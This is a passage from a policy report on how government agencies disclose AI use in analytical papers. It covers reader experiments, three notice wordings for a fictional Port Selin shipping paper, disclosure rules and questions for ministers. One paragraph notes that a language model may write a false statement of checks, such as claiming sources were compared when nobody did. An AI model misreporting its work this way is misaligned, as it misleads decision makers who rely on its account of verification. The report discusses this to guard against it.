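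A small experiment with 40 news readers is more encouraging. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) compared articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one. Trust and subscriptions fell only with the detailed disclosure. Readers checked sources more often with either disclosure than with none, and most often with the detailed one. If the result holds in larger studies, even one line could prompt some checking with little loss of trust, though readers who check more often may not find more errors.

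A label could even make readers more likely to believe an error. The Debrief describes an experiment with accurate and false science posts in the style of the Chinese platform Weibo, and reports that AI labels can make misinformation seem more credible.

Direct evidence about officials is still scarce. *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* registers an experiment, scheduled for July to October 2025, in which policymakers choose between research summaries by experts, by AI, and by AI under expert supervision. The project's description, *GenAI*, says that the participants are Italian and that a first draft is coming soon. The results should show which kind of summary officials prefer, but not how well they detect mistakes.

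A bare "AI-drafted" label doesn't help a minister tell good papers from bad ones, because it is the same on both. Suppose 90 of an agency's 100 AI-drafted papers are sound, and the label leads a minister to set aside one in ten. On average, the minister will set aside nine sound papers and one faulty one. To do better, the minister needs information that differs between the sound papers and the faulty ones.

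### Three notices for the same paper

| Type of notice | Wording for the Port Selin paper | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| General label | "We used AI to help produce this paper." | Trust the whole paper less, or ignore the label |
| The model's role | "A language model searched shipping reports and wrote the first draft. An analyst revised it and set the probability." | Ask what the search missed and how much the analyst changed |
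| Judgments and checks | "A language model wrote the first draft. We compared the statements on pilots' leave and past closures with the embassy report and two shipping reports. No source reports an exercise; we infer one. We have not yet ruled out dredging." | Wait for news about dredging, or decide knowing that this is the weak point |

The general label is better than nothing because it lets the reader ask further questions. But it could mean that a model only corrected the spelling or that it wrote every judgment, and readers will guess differently. The second notice removes most of that ambiguity, though "revised" could still mean two minutes or two days of work.

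The third notice is the most useful to someone deciding about the ships. It takes longer to read, so it should appear beside the key judgments and cover only those. The claims table can go in an annex and the rest of the production record in the archive, following the layers that Hughes and colleagues recommend.

No experiment described here tested the third notice. The case for it rests partly on reasoning and partly on Kim and colleagues' finding that people agreed with wrong answers less often when they could see sources. An agency could test it by giving officials papers with planted errors and one of the three notices, then counting how many errors they question and how many sound judgments they reject.

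Apart from its first sentence, the third notice also suits papers that people wrote without a model. If every paper includes a statement of checks, readers can compare how well each paper was checked, and the mention of a model becomes one detail among several. This might reduce the loss of trust that Schilke and Reimann found, although they found no wording that prevented it.

The main danger is that the notice itself leads readers to trust the paper without good reason. A model can write "we compared the statements with two shipping reports" when nobody did. The release authority should therefore check the notice against the production record before signing, and refuse any notice that repeats stock wording used for every paper.

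### When to disclose

**Always disclosing** is simple because authors do not have to judge how much a model influenced them, which they may not know. It also removes the risk that someone else will expose the use later. The inspectorate that examined the West Midlands case similarly called on safety groups to declare where they have used AI. But office software now includes AI for spelling, translation and search, so nearly every paper would need a notice and readers would start to ignore it.

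**Disclosing only material use** avoids this. The US Department of the Interior (2026) asks for a citation when AI has generated official content or "significantly influenced" it. Its US Geological Survey (USGS) is stricter about scientific work and requires disclosure for most uses, with the tool, version, purpose and extent. The weakness of a materiality rule is that the author usually decides what counts as material, and has a reason to call the model's part small if disclosure reduces trust.

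A clearer test would be whether a mistake by the model could have changed a key judgment or the evidence for it. Finding the sources would count, because a missed dredging notice could change the conclusion. Writing the first draft would also count, even if the analyst later replaced most of the words, but correcting the spelling would not. This test is broader than the US warning rule, which applied only to analysis based solely on AI and which the White House has since rescinded.

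There is a serious argument for **disclosing only to reviewers**, because they can open the sources and question the author, while a minister usually can't. If a label lowers a minister's trust in sound work without helping to find errors, it may be better to tell only the reviewers, who can use the information. The agency is responsible for the paper either way, and it doesn't normally tell readers which software its analysts used.

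But this relies on the review working, and reviewers miss errors too. Not disclosing the use of AI also takes a choice away from the decision maker, who may be willing to accept an unchecked judgment when choosing a shipping route but not when ordering a strike. And if readers learn later that AI was used, they may wonder what else the agency left out.

The best policy combines parts of all three. The agency should record every use, show the record to reviewers, and give readers the third type of notice whenever the use passes the materiality test. If a reader asks about a use below that threshold, the agency should answer directly and truthfully.

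### Questions to ask before acting

Decision makers seldom have time to read a production record, but they can question the person who presents the paper. That person should be able to answer without going back to the model.

1. **What number does "probably" stand for, and would another number change my decision?** The food ministry's detour pays only if the chance of closure is above two-thirds. If an exercise would close the port, the model's 75 percent favours the detour and the author's 60 percent favours carrying on, yet "probably" covers both.
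2. **Which source matters most, and who opened it?** The answer should include a person's name. "The system verified it" is not enough.
3. **What did a source report, and what did we infer?** Here, the official reported a ban on leave. Nobody reported an exercise.
4. **Who reached this conclusion, and had they already read the model's draft?** An analyst who decided first can offer a second opinion. One who read the draft first may only be agreeing with it.
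5. **What else could explain the evidence, and what did we do to find out?** "We phoned the dredging company" is a better answer than "we considered alternatives".
6. **What has nobody checked?** For a paper written in a day, "nothing" is probably wrong.
7. **What could we still learn before I have to decide?** If the dredging company opens at nine and the ships can wait until noon, the minister should wait for the call. If there is no time, it may be possible to choose something easy to reverse, such as slowing the ships down for a day.
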